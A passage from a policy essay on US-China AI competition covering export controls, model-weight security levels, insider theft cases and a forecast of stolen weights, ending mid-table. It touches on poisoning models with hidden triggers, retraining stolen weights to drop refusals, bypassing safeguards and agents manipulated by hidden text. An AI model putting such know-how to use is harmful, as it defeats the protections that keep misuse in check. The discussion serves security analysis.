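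McGuire puts yearly growth in the compute used for frontier training runs at 4.2 times, and Aschenbrenner puts the yearly gain from better methods at 3.2 times. Multiplied together, these come to about 13 times a year. On these figures, a country with a thirteenth of the leader's compute would be a year behind.

| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lag |
|---|---|
| 7 (all AI compute installed since 2022) | 9 months |
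| 25 (Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026) | 15 months |
| 50 (the same, if Huawei's share falls to 2%) | 18 months |
| 100 (the same, if it falls to 1%) | 21 months |

The lag in the first row is slightly longer than the seven-month average on Epoch AI's index. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could errors in any of the inputs. The other rows fall inside Anthropic's range, so a lag of 12 to 24 months is plausible if China has to rely on its own chips. For that to happen, China would have to lose nearly all its other sources of computing power, including smuggled and rented chips, and the chips it has already imported would have to wear out or become obsolete. It seems optimistic to expect this by 2028.

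The formula also gives some support to sceptics such as Mallaby, who think the controls achieve little. Halving China's compute adds only about three months to its lag. Ending all chip smuggling in Asia could barely change the test scores of China's models, even though China would have far fewer chips to run them.

A more serious objection is that the controls push China to replace American technology. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia chips because they were better and had better software. Huawei had few customers for its AI chips, and few programmers learned to use them. The controls gave Huawei a captive market, and the revenue now pays for better chips and factories. On this view, the United States delays China by a few years but then loses both the market and its influence over Chinese laboratories. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued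 along these lines for years and in 2025 called the controls a failure. Nvidia stood to gain billions from looser rules, though the argument could still be right.

Each side makes a claim about what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's side would have to show that China would have bought many more chips and that its laboratories would have used them to build better models. The critics would have to show that Chinese chipmakers would have grown more slowly, and that the extra chips they make because of the controls will eventually outnumber the imports China has lost.

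The licence applications are the best evidence on whether Huawei can replace the imports that the controls block. Companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips, nearly four times Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents. They may well have asked for more than they expected to deliver, since Nvidia will make only 5.9 million chips this year for the whole world. But even if only a quarter of the requests were realistic, the lost imports would roughly equal Huawei's entire output. So for now, substitution can't make up for them, even if we assume, implausibly, that Huawei would have made no chips without the controls.

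The answer could be different by 2030. If the controls caused half of the 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, the gain might exceed the imports China would otherwise have bought, although those imports would have grown too.

I doubt that the controls deserve so much of the credit.

Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips. In the short run, shortages of memory and chipmaking machines also limit Huawei's output more than demand does, and the controls make both scarcer. The critics' argument that controls strengthen China's chip industry is more convincing over a longer period, because a Chinese toolmaker that could never have competed with ASML or Applied Materials now has guaranteed customers.

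China's reluctance to buy H200s complicates the arguments of both sides. If Beijing is turning down good American chips to protect its own industry, selling more of them won't keep China dependent on the United States, as critics of the controls hope it will. But it would also mean that Beijing's refusal, rather than American controls, kept those chips out of China in 2026.

The next year or two should provide a better test. If the November rule works, Chinese companies will lose much of their rented compute starting in February 2027. If their models then fall further behind, Anthropic's view will look stronger. If they stay a few months behind even as their compute shrinks, then either compute matters less than Anthropic thinks or copying makes up for more of the lost compute.

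Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2029 will accept almost any drawbacks for a delay into the 2030s, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades will worry more about the chip industry China will have by the end of it.

### Controlling a model instead of chips

In June 2026 the United States briefly tried to control the models themselves. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

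Anthropic announced on the day it received the order that it had to switch both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It said the technique had turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

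A control on a hosted model can take effect within hours, whereas a control on chipmaking machines takes years. But the control on a hosted model is crude, because an online service can estimate a user's country from an internet address but can't determine their nationality that way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig adds that many companies build models into their own software, so a foreign employee may use a model without logging in to it. Checking every user's nationality would have taken Anthropic far longer than it had.

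The episode was a limited test of whether a state can be kept from frontier AI. It lasted 18 days and concerned a flaw in safeguards more than competition with China. It stopped Chinese laboratories from collecting new outputs from two models, but they could still use outputs they already had, and other American models stayed online. A permanent ban on foreign users would hinder distillation more, but it would also shut out most of the world's customers.

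The order also did nothing to protect the models' weights from theft. The AI Diffusion Rule had created an export-control category for model weights, but BIS never enforced the rule and deleted the category in November 2026. Even if BIS had kept it, a licence requirement would not have stopped spies from copying the weights, because it only restrains companies that seek permission to export.

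## Can a laboratory keep its models and methods from a determined state?

Keeping a finished model from spies depends mainly on the security of the laboratory that built it. Probably no laboratory today could withstand a top-priority operation by the best intelligence services. Within a few years, a laboratory might be able to protect a model that it kept off the internet, at great expense. Methods are harder to protect than models.

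### Five kinds of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, in nine categories. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal logins, break the system that controls access, or bypass it. They can also exploit weaknesses peculiar to AI software, eavesdrop or reach into isolated networks, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products, or recruit people. Strong defences against one category of attack don't make up for weak defences against another, since good encryption won't protect the weights from an engineer who takes a bribe.

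RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can commit to a single operation, and pairs each class with the security level that should stop it.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop it | Routes with over 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 | 0 of 38 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 | 0 |
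| Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | 2 |
| Standard state operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | SL4 | 9 |
| Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 | 20 |

The last column counts the routes with the top score in RAND's table of expert estimates. For top-priority state operations, these include every route in the human category, such as bribery and extortion. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones.

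In giving these scores, the experts assumed a victim with only the most basic security, SL1. They also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker one step closer to the weights, and a complete theft may take several steps. A theft that took five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed 33% of the time (0.8⁵). But a state can usually try again, and three independent attempts would give it a 70% chance of at least one success.

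SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as regular software updates, two-step logins and records of who opened what. At SL2, the laboratory keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them whenever they move and has outsiders review its security. SL3 is the first level to deal with disloyal employees, mainly by letting fewer people work with the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. It also requires a second, independent layer of defence, on the assumption that an attacker has already got in somewhere.

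SL4 is much harder, because the laboratory can no longer trust software alone. Hardware has to limit how much data can leave, and the chips have to shield the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. The laboratory needs four independent layers of defence and a security team that other departments can't overrule. At SL5 it needs eight layers. It must also keep the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users, supervise everyone who goes near the weights, and either make its own hardware and software or get them only from extremely reliable suppliers.

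RAND defines each of the first four levels as "likely" able to stop its class of attacker, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from SL3 being enough against everybody to no system ever being able to seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scores for state attackers are therefore rough averages of guesses. They may well be too low, since several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

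### How long it takes to steal a model

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND expects frontier models to take up terabytes, and a thief who works over a network has to get the whole file out:

time in seconds = file size in bits / outgoing bits per second

A 2-terabyte file (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, so a thief could finish overnight. If the laboratory installs hardware that caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second, the same file takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. The cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it, because it applies to all outgoing traffic, whether or not anyone has identified it as suspicious.

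A patient attacker could still wait 185 days. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. But Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a thief who started on the day an American laboratory released a model would get it only about a month before Chinese laboratories matched it on their own. The theft would gain China more if the laboratory had held the model back from release.

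At one megabit per second, a 200-gigabyte file could be copied out in under 19 days, so the cap has to suit the smallest model worth stealing. The cap also restricts legitimate use. One megabit per second carries about 21,000 words of plain text a second, enough to serve about 500 people at once if each reply arrives at 40 words a second. That is plenty for a research group but far too few for a product with millions of users. RAND's experts had what the study calls a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin normal work. The experts may have disagreed partly because some were picturing a research network and others a public service.

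The cap also does not stop someone from carrying out a disk, or protect a second copy of the weights stored somewhere less secure. It does little against distillation, because the copier learns from answers the laboratory sends out intentionally. It is almost useless for protecting methods, because a one-megabyte document on how to train a model gets through the same capped connection in eight seconds.

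### What laboratories have promised

Laboratories rarely publish how secure they are, partly because the details would help attackers. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart estimated informally that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few very advanced ones might have had parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. The estimate is now a year and a half old.

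Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which is distinct from RAND's SL3, is a set of protections that the company applies to its stronger models. On 14 May 2025 the company widened an exception in a footnote, according to its own log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. Since the change, it has excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders who work for a foreign state. Anthropic counts people as sophisticated insiders if they have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

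That is a large exception, because RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and SL3 is supposed to stop them. Anthropic's standard doesn't claim to stop a state that recruits the right engineer. It does make other thefts harder. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes controls on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The company had also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

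In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains these standards. It quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community when it announced the change (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had earlier promised to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

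The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can do the work of large research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to this unilaterally, because if it paused development to improve security while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The recommendation seems too weak for its stated purpose, which is to stop even teams backed by top-tier states from doing catastrophic harm with stolen weights. States would surely make an AI system that could automate AI research a top-priority target, but RAND designed SL4 to withstand standard operations.

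OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less in 2025. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, examined each company's plans for models that could help people cause mass casualties. DeepMind planned to protect such models to SL2, which isn't meant to stop organised criminals, let alone states. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures. Both companies may have tightened their policies since. Nevo doesn't expect competition to lead companies to better security. A company bears only part of the harm if a state steals or tampers with its model, but all of the disadvantage of slowing down to prevent it.

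### The plan for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier laboratories, wants to make SL5, the highest security level, attainable by 2028 or 2029. In March it published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force wants laboratories to prepare the parts that take years, such as buildings and chips, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to adopt SL5 now.

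Under the draft, a laboratory would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data. Only code that the laboratory had tested and signed could run there. The surrounding rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and normally no windows, and nobody could be in them alone. The laboratory would sort its staff into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for people with more access.

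This would be hard on researchers, who couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, as they do in much AI research. Enclaves in different places couldn't connect directly, so anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. A laboratory that needs the chips of several data centres for its largest run might then have to choose between meeting SL5 and staying at the frontier.

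Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist as a finished product. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of their protections, and commercial chipmakers generally don't design chips to resist attackers who can physically handle them. New security features take years to develop, so laboratories that want them by the end of the decade need to influence chip designs now. There is also no reliable way yet to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on the AI systems themselves.

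An SL5 network couldn't serve the public, because it has no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory whose AI does most of its AI research, so that the model is worth more inside the company than on sale. The leading laboratories may fit that description quite soon, but a company that needs to earn back its training costs from subscriptions doesn't. Such a company could sell a weaker model and keep its strongest one isolated, if its investors and competitors allowed it.

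Nevo thinks full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and need government support. He proposes that the government own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The largest AI data centres already cost that much without the extra security, which makes the figure less forbidding. But it leaves out the losses from slower research, which could well be larger and which nobody has measured properly.

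Anthropic (2026) has become somewhat less sceptical of isolated networks, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In May it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security and was running workloads in it to measure the loss in productivity. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". But it has done little on physical security to match, and it hasn't published the productivity results.

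The schedule may be a bigger problem than the cost. Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that's right, the models that most need SL5 will arrive at least a year before the earliest date the task force hopes to make it available.

### Why know-how is harder to protect

Algorithmic insights are valuable, and a laboratory can't lock them up in one place as it can model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laboratory with year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as much compute as one with the latest. By the lag formula used earlier for chip controls, that adds about five months to the lag, 1.5 times as much as halving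 a country's chip supply.

The study, also from RAND, extends the 2024 framework from weights to methods. It identifies 44 routes by which insights can leak and sets five security levels to match the same five classes of attacker. The experts who took part rated human weaknesses as highly exploitable by every class, including amateurs, because employees unintentionally reveal information in casual conversation and conference talks that anyone present can hear.

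Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, or telling people only what their own work requires, as central to the defence. Suppose each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of everyone else. If 1,000 people know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and if only 50 do, it is about 5%. But the other 950 people then can't build on the method or notice its flaws. Thiergart thinks that compartmentalisation of the kind usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

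At the lowest two levels, the recommended measures are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. The third adds formal rules for classifying information, separates parts of the network and sets up a programme to detect insider threats. The top two would change working life at a laboratory. Researchers might have to pass government-style background checks, work in shielded, isolated rooms, and accept limits on their travel and on whom they could talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more when protecting know-how than when protecting weights, because people use know-how all day.

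Even these measures can't protect what employees remember. A researcher who joins a competitor without taking any documents may still remember which experiments failed, and that can save the new employer months. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. The draft SL5 standard includes post-employment restrictions for people with the most access, but a company has little power over someone who has moved abroad.

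Barring foreigners from American laboratories would be an indiscriminate measure, and it could narrow the American lead even if it reduced theft. Thiergart says an extremely high proportion of the laboratories' technical staff aren't American citizens, that companies couldn't replace some of them, and that government clearances take too long for the industry. If American laboratories turned away Chinese researchers, many would presumably go to work for Chinese laboratories, and China would gain their skills without spying.

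A competitor can also rediscover a method. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model it had trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the details of the training secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published a paper explaining how it had trained it. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, so DeepSeek may not have rediscovered the method entirely on its own. Still, o1's release showed that the approach worked, and knowing that saves a competent laboratory from many dead ends. Secrecy can delay a rival only until the rival works out the method independently, which may take months for an idea that the product reveals and longer for a technique that keeps large training runs stable.

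As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people may need to know any particular method. That could make know-how easier to guard, since more of it would be in code and records that a laboratory can secure. But anyone who gained access to those records could also steal more of it.

### Is state-proof security impossible or only expensive?

Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND points to serious ones at American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. Each attack also costs a state less than outsiders tend to assume, because once an intelligence service has found a flaw in widely used software, it can use that flaw against many targets at almost no extra cost. RAND's experts gave a top-priority operation a 60–80% chance of getting digital access even to an isolated network, although they assumed that the rest of the target's security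 was basic.

RAND assumes a budget of at most $1 billion for a top-priority operation. That is not much for a major state to pay for a frontier model, since the Ascend 950 chips for a single training run of 2025 size would cost $6.6 billion, more than six times as much. Security that only raises the cost of theft would have to raise it very high before a government would rather build the model itself.

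However, RAND excluded from SL5 anything that would require novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. "Currently not possible" meant that nobody had yet built and combined the necessary parts. RAND suggested in 2024 that the most important ones might take about five years, which is close to the task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Governments could also help. Nevo wants the National Security Agency and the CIA to attack laboratories in regular exercises, using methods unavailable to private testers, and intelligence agencies to warn companies about plots against them. He notes that American nuclear regulation provides a precedent for screening staff.

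Moving from SL2 or SL3 to SL4 could prevent many thefts, even if China's best hackers could still get through. A laboratory at SL4 should stop most standard operations, which the most capable states can run more than 100 times a year. Those states would then have to use one of their few top-priority operations, and states with less capable intelligence services might be unable to run one.

The optimists have the better argument about a model that a laboratory keeps to itself, because isolation and a cap on outgoing data address the problem directly and mostly need money and time. The pessimists are right for now about a model that answers millions of people over the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect such a model against the most capable attackers, and the SL5 draft avoids the problem by disconnecting the network. For know-how, a laboratory can realistically aim to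 stay some months ahead of leaks and rediscovery.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

RAND made its estimates in 2024, before AI could do much hacking on its own. In May 2025 Thiergart described a milestone, the use of OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Defenders can fix such a flaw once they find it, but attackers can exploit it if they find it first.

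Attackers have benefited from AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse of its models from December 2025 to August 2026. It includes cases with ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic found that AI helps at nearly every stage of an attack, letting attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. The company knows only about the misuse it caught on its own products.

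RAND's classes depend heavily on the number of skilled people, so this change could make them outdated. If AI let each hacker do the work of ten, a ten-person criminal group could match the 100 people in a standard state operation, though it would still lack a state's legal cover and access to communications networks. A state that already has thousands of hackers would gain less in skill but could run more operations at once. Either way, a laboratory that reached SL3 by 2024 standards may now face attacks that call for SL4.

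Nevo thinks attackers will adopt new AI tools faster than defenders, who have to test them, get approval and coordinate changes across important systems. That is probably true of a hospital or a power company, but a frontier laboratory has better engineers and can use its newest model on its own code before outsiders can use it. In October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. If a laboratory's model finds a flaw six months before an attacker's model could, the laboratory has time for a fix that takes two months, but if a supplier has to make the fix and takes nine, the laboratory is exposed for three months. The laboratory's head start shrinks if the attacker can use the same American model through a false account, or has found the flaw without AI.

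Anthropic's tests suggest how much time AI could save defenders. The company built an automated system to look for ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared the results with those of outsiders it had paid to do the same. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Getting around a model's safeguards is a different task from breaking into a network, but in both cases automation helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

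Laboratories also create new security risks when they use AI. An AI agent that can read internal files and run code is in effect another insider, and an attacker may be able to manipulate it with text hidden in the data it reads. Thiergart and colleagues include misaligned or compromised AI models among the threats SL5 must address, but they leave specific protections against misaligned models to a later draft.

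For now, AI probably favours attackers against most organisations, but at a frontier laboratory the balance depends on how fast it can fix the vulnerabilities its own models find. AI-written patches won't stop an employee from selling secrets, though AI may help to catch one who does. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, with AI checking them for signs of theft by staff or by AI systems, because no human security team could read that much.

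## What has been stolen so far, and how much would a stolen model be worth?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The thefts and leaks on record involve documents about chips and data centres, internal messages, application code and unauthorised use of a model. Some of this could save a rival time, but none of it would give the rival a frontier model.

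### Employees accused of taking secrets

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding's. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google found these uploads about 19 months after they began, once it learned that he had pitched his own startup to investors in Beijing.

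In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts because he found no evidence connecting Ding's Chinese associates to the state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

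The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A court has established that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did it for the Chinese state, though accounts from before August often say he did. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts.

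In February 2026 prosecutors charged three more engineers with conspiracy to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* says they moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. Prosecutors didn't charge them with economic espionage, so they don't have to show that the engineers meant to help Iran's government.

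In the most recent case, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Dunya News' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and charged him with planting the recorder about two days before it was found. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

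Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight after the arrest (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). They made these allegations in a memo arguing that he should stay in jail, and a job offer doesn't show that anyone in Riyadh asked for recordings. Alfozan is now free on bond, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

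### Intrusions and leaks

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. According to the newspaper, the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company had told its staff and board, but it didn't tell the FBI because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

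*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on laboratory security, cites three lapses at Anthropic within a few weeks in spring 2026 as signs of low baseline security. In one, in March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview, an unannounced model with strong hacking abilities. In another, later that month, the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which passes instructions to the model and lets it edit files and run commands. A competitor could learn from the code how Anthropic builds the product, but couldn't use it to run the model. Any intelligence service could have downloaded a copy without spying.

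In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched it for a limited set of partners. The group didn't get the weights, so it could use the model only while that access lasted. No public evidence connects the group to a government.

Weights have leaked from other companies. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. Neither was a frontier model, and neither leak appears to have been a state operation. Both leaks became known because the leakers published the files, which a spy would have no reason to do.

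### Has a state stolen a frontier model in secret?

China's record of hacking in other fields makes such a theft plausible. Lohn's testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), traces that record to the Titan Rain attacks on the American government and its defence contractors more than 20 years ago. In 2009 Operation Aurora took intellectual property from American technology companies. Chinese hackers later stole government personnel records and, from the credit agency Equifax, data on about half of all Americans, and the Volt Typhoon group broke into critical infrastructure. Mahmood adds Salt Typhoon, which broke into American broadband providers to spy on politicians and intelligence agencies, and a Chinese group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees.

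Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until models recently became good at hacking. China can't test Mythos as a customer, so it would have to steal the model to learn what Mythos can do. The companies developing such models also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which a spy agency might well want more than the weights. If Lohn is right, the lack of known thefts before 2026 may partly reflect a lack of effort, which makes it weaker evidence about the next few years.

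Weak security also makes secret theft plausible. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below SL3, a security level not meant to stop states. Anthropic objects that RAND made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic said its safeguards didn't cover state attackers using previously unknown flaws.

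A laboratory may not know that anything has been stolen, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Google took about 19 months to find uploads that an employee had made using a notes app, and a state's hackers would probably conceal a theft better.

A laboratory that discovers a theft may still keep quiet. Disclosure could drive away customers and investors, and investigators may want to watch the intruder for a while. The law also requires little disclosure. California's SB 53, one of the first American laws on frontier AI, requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Lohn wants federal rules, which could at least require companies to report breaches.

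Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe states regularly steal frontier weights. His source is a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which drew on people it didn't name. Some of them may know about secret investigations, while others may work somewhere with poor security and assume the worst, and outsiders can't tell which are which.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence may mean. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights. Suppose also that laboratories notice half of such thefts and that the public hears about 40% of those. The public would then hear about 20% of all thefts and miss 80%:

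chance of a theft, given silence = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

So the silence lowers the estimate only from 50% to 44%. If the public would hear of 80% of thefts, the estimate falls to 17%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often such thefts become public, and nobody has good data on that.

The silence is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If China had passed stolen weights to its commercial laboratories, their models would probably have caught up with American ones for a while, but the gap on Epoch AI's index never fell below four months between 2023 and January 2026. An American laboratory could also recognise its own weights if a Chinese company published them. When the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies in September of extracting American capabilities, they described distillation (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is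 Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). None of this rules out a theft that an intelligence service kept to itself.

### What a thief could do with the weights

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a 2-terabyte model, and about 32 leave some memory free for processing tasks. If each copy can handle 50 tasks at once, 320 chips can run ten copies and handle 500 tasks at a time. That might be plenty for a spy agency looking for flaws in software. A data centre with 80,000 chips could run 2,500 copies and handle 125,000 tasks at a time. That would amount to a large workforce, but only a small share of a country of 1.4 billion people could use it at once. The United States could still run about nine times as many copies, based on Parrack's estimate of the two countries' compute.

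Deploying stolen weights would probably take some time, although Mahmood says a thief could do it immediately. The file contains the model's numbers but not necessarily the program that uses them, so a thief who didn't also steal the program would have to reconstruct it. Engineers might also have to adapt a model designed for Nvidia's or Google's chips to run on Huawei's. A good laboratory could probably do this work in weeks or months, while a state without one might struggle for longer.

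The thief would escape most of the developer's safeguards. Many are separate programs that check users' requests, and these would remain on the developer's servers. The thief could also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

But the thief couldn't be sure that the model was safe to use. Someone who controls part of a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. Researchers have done this with as few as 250 documents, and Mahmood says such triggers are nearly impossible to detect. Lohn thinks the Chinese government already worries about foreign developers doing this. The leaked Claude Code source contained a routine for poisoning models meant to copy the product. A careful thief might therefore use a stolen model to search for software flaws, where people can check each result, but keep it away from military networks.

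Building the next model is harder, because the weights don't reveal what data the developer used, which experiments failed or how its staff kept a long training run stable. Lohn makes a similar point about extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of mostly unwritten experience to keep running. He expects this protection to weaken across the economy, because companies are writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it.

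A thief with its own researchers could still do more with the weights than run the model. It could train the model further instead of starting from scratch, or use it to write code and design experiments. How much this helped would depend on how many chips the thief had left for research.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, contains the best-known account of such a theft. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and Eli Lifland co-wrote it. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the field, and China's best laboratory, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

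In the story, Chinese spies regularly pick up OpenBrain's algorithmic insights. Stealing the weights is a bigger operation, and they think they might manage it only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. So China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one, which OpenBrain may by then have protected too well. They wait until February 2027, then steal Agent-2, which has tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. China doesn't overtake the United States, though by the autumn it is only about two months behind.

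Some of this is close to how things stand in December 2026. China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 12% in the story, and the story's OpenBrain had reached SL3 before the theft. The speed of research is much less certain. In December 2025 the team that wrote the story published a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of programming a few years later than the story does. In spring 2026 the team moved its estimates part of the way back. These revisions changed when AI was expected to automate research, but they didn't withdraw the theft. A later date would still affect the theft, because it would give laboratories more time to reach SL4 or SL5 and China more time to make chips.

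### How long would the gain last?

A simple model helps here, though it's only an illustration. Suppose a theft cuts the thief's lag to zero and both countries then continue at constant speeds:

lag in months = (1 − thief's speed / leader's speed) × months since the theft

If the thief progresses at half the leader's speed, it falls half a month further behind each month, so a seven-month lag returns after 14 months.

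| Thief's speed, as a share of the leader's | Lag one year after the theft | When a seven-month lag returns |
|---|---|---|
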